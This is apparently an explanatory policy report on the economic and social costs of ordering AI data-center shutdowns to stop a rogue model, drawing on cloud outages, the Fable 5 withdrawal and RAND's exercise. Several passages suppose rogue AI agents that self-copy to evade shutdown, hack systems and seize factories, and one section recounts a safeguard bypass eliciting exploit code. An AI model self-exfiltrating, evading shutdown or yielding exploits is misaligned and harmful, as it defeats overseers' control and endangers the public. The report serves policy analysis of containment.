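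It is also hard to tell how much public agencies depend on AI. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry can describe a pilot project with three users or a system that screens every application, so the number of entries doesn't measure dependence. The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses, so it leaves out benefits offices and police departments. Its 27.6% figure for health care and social assistance includes small practices and nursing homes as well as hospitals, and it doesn't distinguish between using AI to draft a newsletter and using it to read an X-ray.

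The effect of a shutdown on a service depends on how the service handles the model being unavailable. Engineers say that a system "fails open" if it carries on without the missing check and "fails closed" if it refuses to proceed. If a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud, a system that fails open lets payments through unscreened, which makes fraud easier, while one that fails closed stops customers from paying. The Al Habtoor essay predicts both fraud and blocked payments, but the bank has usually chosen in advance which of the two to risk for any one payment. Public agencies make the same choice, sometimes without realizing it.

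The hypothetical cases below show how differently a shutdown could affect the same service.

| Service | AI helps the staff | The service needs AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Doctors write their own notes and see fewer patients | A warning that only the model gives never reaches the nurse |
| Benefits office | Clerks read the claims, and payments come later | Payments stop because each one needs the model's check |
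| Emergency calls | Call takers type their own notes or find an interpreter | Callers whom an AI agent would have answered wait for a person |
| Cyber defense | Analysts sort alerts by hand and fall behind | Automatic blocking stops, and intruders get in |

Even a shutdown that only slows a service down can do lasting harm, because work piles up. For example, a benefits office might receive 1,000 claims a day and be able to process 1,050 with AI but only 800 without it. After a five-day shutdown, 1,000 claims are waiting. Once the AI model returns, the office can reduce the backlog by only 50 claims a day, so it needs another twenty working days to catch up. *Restraint-Induced Loss* mentions models of this kind for the backlogs that follow an outage, which treat work like water flowing into and out of a tank.

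By the same arithmetic, an office that uses AI only as much as the average American workplace does would not develop a backlog without it. If AI reduces the time needed by about 2%, the office could still process about 1,028 claims a day after losing it. A backlog forms only when the capacity that AI adds is larger than the office's slack. Public agencies are often short of staff, which leaves them little slack, and an agency that used AI to avoid hiring would have the least.

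A brief interruption at an emergency call center can matter more than a week's delay in a benefits office, because a caller who hangs up after two minutes may already have come to harm by the time anyone calls back. But a call center designed for emergencies should have a way to send calls to people when a machine fails. Officials could cheaply test whether theirs does by switching the AI model off for an hour on a quiet morning, with extra staff present.

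Cyber defense is a different case because an opponent can take advantage of the shutdown. Criminals who run downloaded models on their own machines, or on machines abroad, can ignore an American order. Defenders who use commercial models would lose them on the same day. The order could therefore give human attackers an opening. If the rogue model itself is breaking into computers, the order would also give an opening to any copy the shutdown missed. Exempting defenders solves this problem but leaves some chips running, and officials would have to watch those chips closely.

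The hospital, the emergency call center and the defenders may account for a tiny part of the $1 billion a day, but they would probably account for a much larger part of the deaths and of the pressure on a governor to end the shutdown. Keeping a small reserve of computing power for them, on machines investigators have already checked, would cost little compared with the value of the service it preserved.

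### Why the stock market is a separate exposure

AI's weight in the stock market is a poor measure of how much people would miss chatbots next week, because share prices reflect the profits that investors expect over many years. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) tracks a group of companies whose share of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 12.4% to 11.2% in the last two months of 2025, although no shutdown took place in that time.

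Yglesias's argument is about investment, which is also different from service. Building a data center adds to national output even if nobody ever uses the chips, so AI can account for a large share of recent growth while most executives report no effect on productivity. A one-week inference shutdown wouldn't necessarily stop any construction.

An order could still move markets, because investors might conclude from it that governments will close data centers again, that customers will hesitate to rely on AI, or that the models are more dangerous than they had thought. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, so a loss of that optimism could have a large effect. If the S&P 500 is worth $60 trillion, the companies in the Federal Reserve's chart are worth about $6.7 trillion. A 10% fall in their shares would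 erase $670 billion, more than a hundred times the value of the AI service lost in a week.

The $670 billion fall in share values doesn't belong in the action threshold as part of *C*, because it reflects a new estimate of future profits, some of which may go to other companies. It doesn't take away the hospital's beds or the programmer's skills. But part of the fall would do real damage. If shareholders cut their spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, they would spend $20 billion less, which is four times the cost of the lost service. Companies that borrowed against their shares or data centers might also have trouble raising money.

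The order would not be the only cause of this fall. News that a rogue model might be loose in an American data center could frighten investors even if officials did nothing, and a shutdown that visibly worked might calm them. But the order and the news would probably arrive on the same day, so nobody could separate their effects. A governor who fears being held responsible for a crash may count the entire fall as a cost of the order. Using $670 billion as the cost instead of $5 billion raises the threshold in the $10 trillion example from 0.1% to about 13%, so a 10% suspicion no longer justifies the order.

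## What failures of clouds, data centers and networks have cost

The estimate of $1 billion per working day covers only the loss of generative AI. An order that closed a general-purpose data center would also stop websites, payments and government systems. Accidents have stopped such services several times since 2024, and analysts have estimated the cost. The extent to which those estimates apply to a shutdown order depends partly on how often AI chips share a building with ordinary computers.

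### AI's share of the data center

Gartner (2026), a research firm, expects the world's data centers to need 132 gigawatts of power in 2026, up from 104 in 2025, and AI servers to use 31% of the centers' electricity. Tom's Hardware puts AI's share in 2025 at roughly 20%. In its breakdown of Gartner's forecast, conventional servers and cooling each use about 195 terawatt-hours in 2026. TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* gives 175 terawatt-hours for AI servers and an AI share of 36% in the United States. Excluding cooling, which both kinds of server need, AI accounts for 47% of server electricity, and Gartner expects it to overtake conventional computing in 2027.

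These figures are uncertain. ABI Research's *Active Data Center IT Capacity by Workload* (2026) forecasts that AI will overtake other workloads only in the early 2030s. But it counts 24.4 gigawatts of active capacity in 2025, less than a quarter of Gartner's total, so the two firms are evidently measuring different things. Official statistics can't resolve this, because the international data behind Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) don't separate AI from other uses.

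A governor couldn't determine what a particular building contains from even a perfect global figure. A 31% share could mean that three in ten buildings contain only AI, or that AI makes up three-tenths of every building. Some sites exist mainly for AI, and closing one would interrupt few unrelated services. They still contain some conventional servers, which, as ABI Research explains, assign work to the AI chips and move and store data. A large cloud provider's building may also hold a bank's database.

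An outage in London in October 2026 suggests what closing a single data center could do. An underground cable failed outside a Google data center, and a misconfigured control system delayed the return of power. The building was one of three zones that Google offers in London so that customers can spread their risk. The outage still disrupted services for about six hours and affected banks, courts and hospitals, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.

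### Five failures

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers running Microsoft Windows. Doan and Day (2024) report that it hit 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows devices. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, which took days. Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, found in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover. Its *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated that the average large airline lost $143 million and the average large manufacturer $6 million. Health care lost the most of any sector, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

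The event closest to a facility shutdown was a fire on September 26, 2025, at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, South Korea, which runs computers for government agencies. The fire broke out while workers were moving batteries, and 647 systems stopped. Asia Business Daily's *Administrative System Recovery Rate at 7.3%* reports that the fire damaged only 96 of them. Staff switched off the other 551 as a precaution because the cooling had failed. The country lost its postal systems, 119 emergency call service and public warning systems, according to *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025). The fire also destroyed the work files of about 750,000 officials.

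On October 2, 110 of the 647 systems were running again, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. Even if all 110 were undamaged systems, four-fifths of the undamaged group was still off, partly because workers had to clean dust out of the equipment. Only 28 systems had a backup server, and none of those were among the 96 that burned, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Some manual procedures worked. For example, immigration officers entered Korean addresses for arriving travelers who couldn't do so in an online form, according to the South Korean Ministry of Justice's *Korea’s E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). These accounts give numbers of systems and files but no total cost in money.

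The Amazon Web Services outage of October 20, 2025, began when a bug in software that maintains network addresses erased the address of one of Amazon's databases in us-east-1, a group of data centers in Virginia. Other services that needed the database then failed. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) describes a severe phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes, which hit most customers in the region, and a second phase of 7.5 hours. About 70,000 organizations lost some service, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025).

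Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, failed on November 18, 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's machine-learning model for detecting bots, and the oversized file crashed the software that handles traffic. For roughly three and a half hours, visitors to many sites saw only an error page. Some customers temporarily moved their sites off Cloudflare but lost its protection against malicious traffic, and many others couldn't move (Krebs on Security, 2025).

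The largest failure of 2026 was probably the November 12 outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office software. A July update had left a defect in the servers that connect users to the service, and extra traffic arrived while nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was unavailable. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes how each server that failed passed its traffic to the next, until more than 80% were unresponsive. Microsoft estimated in a preliminary review that the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (EconoTimes, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*, 2026). Although the defect was in ordinary servers, the outage also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot (Microsoft, 2026).

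### What the estimates count

Most published figures measure insured losses (what insurers expect to pay out), company losses (a business's lost revenue plus its extra expenses), or lost output (what the whole economy failed to produce). Lost output is the measure that belongs in the action threshold as *C*.

Claims Journal (2024) reports an estimate for the CrowdStrike outage by CyberCube, a firm that models risk for insurers, and TweakTown's *Global Windows outage estimated to cost Earth multiple billions* reports one by Parametrix's chief executive. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) covers the Amazon outage, and Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage* covers the one at Cloudflare. Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) collects insurance estimates for the Microsoft outage, and Ehsan's *We Let the World Down* (2026) gives Microsoft's own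 loss. The broadest estimate for the Microsoft outage comes from the consultancy Anderson Economic Group, which the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN cites in *研报警示：科技故障经济损失已超自然灾害* (2026).

| Failure | Estimate | Who made it | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft | Parametrix |
| CrowdStrike | $0.4–1.5 billion | CyberCube | Insured losses, worldwide | Claims Journal |
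| CrowdStrike | About $15 billion | Parametrix's chief executive | Financial losses, worldwide | TweakTown |
| Amazon | $500–650 million | Parametrix | Losses of US companies | Insurance Edge |
| Amazon | $38–581 million, probably about $40 million | CyberCube | Insured losses, worldwide | Insurance Journal |
| Cloudflare | Over $250 million | Forrester | Losses of affected businesses | Forrester |
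| Microsoft | Probably under $100 million | CyberCube | Insured losses, worldwide | Howard |
| Microsoft | $700 million | Acrisure, an insurance broker | Insured losses | Howard |
| Microsoft | Over $200 million | Microsoft | Its own lost revenue | Ehsan |
| Microsoft | Nearly $500 million | CNBC | Microsoft's lost revenue | Ehsan |
| Microsoft | About $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Losses of businesses and users, worldwide | CFi.CN |

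The estimates for Microsoft's outage differ by a factor of 70 or more, mostly because they measure different things. A governor who estimated the cost of a shutdown from insured losses would badly underestimate it, because insurance covers very little of the loss from an outage. Parametrix thought insurers would pay no more than 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's CrowdStrike losses, and Howard notes that policies commonly pay nothing for the first eight to twelve hours.

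Anderson's figure comes closest to measuring lost output. It works out at about $17 for each of the 420 million people affected, which is what 20 minutes of an average American employee's time costs a private employer. That is believable for a day without email, but probably too high if it includes work postponed from Thursday to Friday. Kevin Sylwester, an economist quoted in Southern Illinois University's *SIU experts* (2026), thought the total effect would be small if activity rebounded the next day, and doubted that it would be visible in national statistics six months later.

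Anderson also estimated American losses from the Microsoft outage and a failure of the Federal Aviation Administration's network the next day at $6.1 billion. The aviation failure, which grounded flights nationwide, accounts for $1.9 billion, and the Microsoft outage accounts for the other $4.2 billion. If a shutdown order cost $4.2 billion, the action threshold would be less than 0.1% in the $10 trillion example and 42% for the agent on leased computers, which would do $20 billion of harm. Officials could accept a day of such disruption on slight evidence if they feared a catastrophe, but they would need strong evidence to accept it to stop an ordinary criminal intrusion.

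### How economists price an internet shutdown

Governments sometimes switch off the internet on purpose, often during protests or elections. The usual way to estimate the cost is a short formula:

cost = output per day × digital share × number of days

The digital share is the part of the economy assumed to stop. In early 2011, Egypt's government cut off internet access for five days during mass protests. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. Egypt produced a little over $200 billion a year, or about $600 million a day. Telecommunications and internet services made up at least 3% of that, which is $18 million a day, or $90 million over five days.

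The result depends almost entirely on the digital share. A share of 10% would have given $300 million. The OECD counted only the revenue that communications companies lost, and left out call centers, tourism and online trade.

The Cloudflare outage shows how much such a narrow count can leave out. Forrester estimated that Shopify, whose software runs online stores, lost just over $4 million directly, but that the stores themselves could have lost more than $170 million in sales. Counting only Shopify's loss would therefore leave out more than 97% of the two losses combined. However, lost sales overstate lost output, because many shoppers buy later and stores keep the goods they don't sell. Suppose that 80% of the sales took place later and that half the value of the rest was goods the stores still had. The real loss would then be about $17 million, a tenth of the stores' lost sales but still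 four times Shopify's own loss.

The formula also does badly when applied to Microsoft's outage. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis put the digital economy at about 10% of national output in 2022. If the United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, a day without its whole digital economy should cost about $8 billion. Anderson's estimate for the loss of one company's office software is $4.2 billion, about half of that, although most websites, phones and payment systems kept working. The formula is probably too low, because people outside the digital economy also need email to do their jobs, and Anderson's figure is probably too high, because it includes postponed work. The formula is useful for deciding whether a shutdown would cost millions or billions, but it is too crude for choosing between two shutdown orders of similar size.

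### From an hour to several weeks

The formula also assumes that the tenth day of a shutdown costs as much as the first. This is hard to test against real failures because each failure hit different services. The table divides some of the estimates by duration. It also includes a forecast, from an older model described by Verisk, of the cost of a top cloud provider going offline in the United States.

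| Failure | Duration | Estimated loss | Loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | About 3.5 hours | Over $250 million, affected businesses | Over $71 million |
| Amazon | About 10 hours | $500–650 million, US companies | $50–64 million |
| Microsoft | About 24 hours | $7 billion, worldwide | $290 million |
| Top cloud provider (model) | 3 to 6 days | $15 billion, United States | $100–210 million |

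The losses per hour don't rise or fall steadily with duration, so they shouldn't be fitted to a curve. Suppose a distributor of machine parts can't take orders. After an hour, it has lost almost nothing, because customers try again. After a day, it is paying staff to wait and will later pay them overtime. After a week, factories run out of parts and their assembly lines stop, so the loss per day is much higher and falls mostly on other companies. After a month, the factories have found another supplier or gone back to ordering by phone. The loss per day to the economy falls again, though the distributor may never get those customers back.

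The first hour of an outage costs little, except for emergency services. A broad shutdown order could prevent the recovery that comes in an outage's last stage. After drone strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon sites, according to Haranas. They could do that because those sites were open, and a broad order could close them too.

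Insurers expect long outages to cost far more than short ones. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* describes a 2019 model by the broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, which estimated that a long failure of a major cloud provider would cause $14.3 billion in insured losses. That is more than 350 times the loss CyberCube thought likely from Amazon's outage. Part of the gap comes from policies' waiting periods, which exclude most of a short outage but little of a long one.

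Customers recover from the same outage at different times. Zywave (2025) cites a Moody's study of more than 570 service providers that used Amazon's cloud, which found that 38% were running again within five hours and 79% within twelve, but a few needed more than a day. Assuming that every customer was down for the official length of the outage would overstate the loss for most of them and understate it for the slowest to recover.

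Restarting can take longer than the event that caused the shutdown. When Microsoft's engineers brought servers back, the waiting traffic crashed them again, and the company's automatic recovery tools weren't designed for such a wide failure. AI services could have the same problem after a broad shutdown, because customers' software tends to repeat failed requests and thousands of agents might resume their tasks at once. Operators could avoid it by readmitting customers in groups, which would lengthen the shutdown for those readmitted last.

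South Korea's recovery took much longer. The fire burned for less than a day, but Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%* (2025) reports that only 25.8% of services were back on October 8. W.Media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reports that 450 of 709 affected services, on a revised count, were back by October 23, which left more than a third still off. If recovery was steady between these dates, the service lost by October 23 was equivalent to an 18-day outage of every affected system. Engineers restored some of the most important systems early, so the loss in value was smaller than 18 days suggests. A deliberate shutdown wouldn't leave soot in the machines, but investigators might need to check each one for copies of the model before anyone could switch it back on.

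### How an order differs from an accident

None of these failures came with a warning, but officials could announce a shutdown in advance. With even an hour's notice, a hospital could print its medication lists, and a data center operator could save its customers' work and shut systems down in a sensible order. But the rogue model might use that hour to copy itself elsewhere, so officials would have to weigh the losses that notice would prevent against that risk.

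Unlike an accident, an order can also make exceptions. If officials had closed the Daejeon center deliberately, they could have kept the emergency call system running while they stopped the rest, provided they knew which machines it used. Losses from accidents are therefore likely to be higher than those from a well-prepared order against a single building. They may be lower than those from a broad shutdown, which would leave customers no other provider.

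Insurance might not cover a government-ordered shutdown the way it covers an outage. Howard reports CyberCube's view that policies cover an outage like Microsoft's only if they extend to non-malicious system failures at an outside provider. A government order may not count as a system failure, so businesses might have to bear the whole loss themselves, which would give them more reason to fight the order in court.

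The biggest difference is that businesses don't know when a broad shutdown will end. A business sends its staff home if it expects to wait a day, but lays them off or buys another system if it expects to wait three months. It has to choose before it knows how long the shutdown will last, so an order that officials lift after two days could cost more than a two-day accident if enough businesses had prepared for a long shutdown.

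## What officials have done when stopping something was costly

In June 2026, the US government forced a company to withdraw two AI models that people were using around the world. This is the closest real case to an official inference shutdown, although the models weren't rogue and other models kept running. Evidence about costlier decisions has to come from simulations and from other industries, where regulators have grounded aircraft and a utility has cut power to whole counties to prevent fires.

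### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

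Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

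The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the company refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat and was given 90 minutes to pull the model. International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats that claim but also mentions several calls in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Officials therefore seem to have tried persuasion at some point, even if the deadline surprised the company.

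*Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) covers the negotiations that followed the ban, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) covers the return of the models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The order arrives, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| June 15 | Anthropic meets Commerce officials, while more than 100 cybersecurity experts call for a reversal |
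| June 26 | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| June 30 | The government lifts the order |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

It is unclear how much harm the order prevented. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested several other models, including its own older ones and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could write the same exploit code. If so, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have used another model. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter made the restored product slightly less useful because it also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.

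### What customers and Anthropic lost

Fortune (2026) reported that customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. For most people, then, the loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model, for under three weeks. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so although Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people," few businesses can have rebuilt their work around it. Few had built anything on Tay or Galactica either before Microsoft and Meta withdrew them.

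Cyber defenders using Mythos 5 probably had the most to lose, since Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt defenders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar argument. Officials may have partly agreed, since they restored Mythos 5 to selected organizations four days before lifting the order.

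Foreign customers had no warning and little legal protection. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article for British businesses, notes that Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and that they exclude liability for the customer's losses. In the article's example, an accountancy practice that uses an AI agent to take on new clients might tolerate a few days without it, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

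Coverage of Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale gives no dollar figure for the June withdrawal. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that similar orders could follow and cause "significant reputational harm," according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning about "material revenue losses" concerned a different dispute. In February, the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that, in the public version of the filing, the company also warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety.

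Anthropic's revenue puts a rough ceiling on its direct loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% in three months. These figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion for April to June, or $127 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. It probably lost only a small part of this, because its older models stayed on sale. If customers cut their spending by 5%, for example, the loss would be about $120 million. A loss of that size would be hard to see in the accounts, because revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second.

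The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, about three months before the order, gives evidence of how long switching takes. In mid-June, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models (Fortune, 2026). The announcement was a boast during a feud, but it implies that up to a third of the workflows still ran on Anthropic's models after three months of trying to leave.

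### A legal power that officials found in a hurry

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in an early analysis of the order, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that Commerce most likely relied on export regulations that normally cover goods and technical information. These rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce can also impose a license requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and without the usual public comment period. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

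How far this power extends depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The export could be the model's weights. This fits the rules best, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so the control would affect only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the flaw.
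- The export could be a dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include such an answer.
- The export could be any use of the model at all. This is the broadest reading and the most doubtful, because export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

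The order as Anthropic described it matches the broadest reading. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also questions the legal basis and notes that the letter applied its license requirement to the two models by name rather than to particular outputs.

These doubts did not slow officials, who acted no more than three days after the models' release. That is evidence against the view that missing authority is the main obstacle to a shutdown. When officials wanted to stop a model badly enough, they found a plausible power and used it. But the letter worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed the same evening. It would not have stopped a copy on someone else's machines. Anthropic also agreed in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory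 outside testing two days earlier. A company that rejected that principle might have gone to court before complying.

The order is weak evidence that officials would accept a high cost. It formally barred only foreigners, so officials may not have planned on a worldwide withdrawal, although Sacks's account suggests that they would have welcomed one. The cost also fell largely on a company the administration was already fighting. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Officials who are happy to hurt one company might be much more reluctant to close data centers that serve everyone.

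Economic cost may have mattered more to how long the order lasted. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that both sides wanted a quick end, the government because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. This is his reading of their motives, but the speed of the settlement is consistent with it.

### Fifty people and a robot insurgency

RAND's simulated National Security Council meetings tested a much more dangerous situation. Smith and colleagues ran their "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 14, 13, 12 and 11 participants. Of these 50 people, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, but nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

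Each exercise began after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants, and intelligence reports described similar attacks abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible. Participants discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared and recommended a response to the president. In the second half, they learned that the attackers were rogue AI agents, which were by then taking over factories.

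Participants spent most of the first half trying to determine who was responsible, because a wrong guess could make things worse. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask it for close cooperation at the same time. If it was terrorists, the response would have needed a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

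Participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame. They listed stronger defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications, plans to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, and the isolation of data centers that might be compromised. The last of these suggests that a targeted measure need not wait for attribution, since a data center operator can disconnect a suspicious group of machines without knowing whether the intruder is Chinese or an AI.

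In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could shut down all of them at once. They asked which ones were riskiest and how to switch off only those. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines in case an attacker disabled the software ones. Once they knew about the rogue agents, they suggested counterattacks ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

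Participants expected their emergency measures to have large social and economic side effects and asked for estimates, but nobody could provide them. Nothing in the published account suggests that they rejected a shutdown as too expensive. The prospect of further attacks moved them toward aggressive prevention, even if it was disruptive. In every run, some participants also wanted plans for developing AI defenses quickly, which would be difficult during a broad inference shutdown.

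These results are better evidence of what informed people would ask for than of what officials would do. The fictional staffs had already given the participants options, and in the scenario 26 people had died before the discussion began. A version with no deaths and a 10% suspicion would be a better test of whether cost deters people. RAND could also give only half the groups an estimate of the economic damage, then compare the two halves' recommendations.

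### Two decisions about aircraft

On September 11, 2001, American officials ordered a halt to all air travel in the country within an hour of the first attack. Hijackers flew one airliner into the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. and another at 9:03. According to the 9/11 Commission, controllers closed the airspace around New York about two minutes later, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide at around 9:25. At 9:42, after news that a third plane had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. It was his first day in the job, and no one had given such an order before. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

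Sliney did not know how many other planes had hijackers aboard or who had sent them, but landing the planes made sense whatever the answers were. The order widened from one region to the whole country in about 40 minutes, and a manager could give it without first convening the cabinet.

Airlines could start flying again on September 13, under new security rules. They had taken in about $130 billion in 2000, or roughly $360 million a day, so two days on the ground cost them about $700 million in revenue. Congress soon offered them up to $5 billion in compensation, which also covered losses in the following months, when many people were afraid to fly. In November, Congress moved airport screening to a new federal agency.

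The FAA was much slower with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day. The European Union and many other countries followed on March 12, while the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the plane. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump that day to vouch for it. On March 13, the FAA grounded the plane, citing evidence from the crash site and new satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights.

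The grounding came three days after the second crash and four and a half months after the first. Between the crashes, the FAA had estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the flight-control software. It judged that new instructions to pilots would make the plane safe enough until then. This is a rare case in which an agency estimated a risk in numbers before a disaster and chose to wait.

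Cost may or may not explain why the FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. In January 2020, Boeing put its losses at more than $18 billion, but they came from a worldwide grounding of about 20 months, and the planes would not have kept flying in Europe or China even if the FAA had refused to ground them in March 2019. The American order grounded only about 70 more planes, and airlines could use other aircraft. China had more of the planes than the United States and acted first, so the number of canceled flights is a poor explanation for the delay. But Boeing is an American company, and the FAA's close relationship with it may have made the agency slower. So may the FAA's insistence on data, which it gave as its reason at the time.

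Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft in 2020. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, although nobody had died and without waiting for foreign regulators to act first. The agency had presumably learned from the 2019 MAX grounding, but grounding planes for an inspection also costs much less than grounding them for a redesign.

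### Cutting the power before a fire

Of the older cases, California's preventive power cuts are the closest to a shutdown ordered on suspicion alone. Strong, dry winds can damage power lines and start fires. A utility can prevent some of these fires by switching off the lines before the wind arrives, but on any given day the lines might not have started a fire even if they had stayed on.

In November 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility for much of northern California, warned customers that it might cut their power, then decided against it. One of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The planned cut wouldn't have included that high-voltage line, but PG&E became more willing to cut power after the fire. In January 2019, it filed for bankruptcy because of its liability for fires. On October 9, it began cutting power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses,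 and later that month it cut off over 900,000.

The utility had several days of weather forecasts, so it could warn people, but its website crashed when they tried to find out whether they would lose power. Michael Wara, a climate policy researcher at Stanford, estimated that the October 9 cut could cost customers as much as $2.5 billion. The Camp Fire caused about $16.5 billion in damage. Leaving aside deaths, a $2.5 billion cut that was certain to prevent a fire of that size would pay for itself if the chance of the fire without the cut were at least about 15%. The chance on a typical windy day is probably much lower, which suggests that the first cuts were too broad.

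PG&E's incentives differed from those of a governor or an AI company. It could be liable for billions of dollars if its lines started a fire, but it did not have to cover what customers lost in a blackout. A decision-maker in that position will cut the power too readily. Regulators later penalized PG&E for mishandling the 2019 cuts, and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed it to compensate customers.

Even these broad cuts missed a source of fire. On October 23, 2019, the Kincade Fire started under a high-voltage line that PG&E had left on while it switched off smaller lines nearby. The fire destroyed more than 370 buildings. An order to close several data centers could fail the same way if it exempted the machine that most needed to be shut down.

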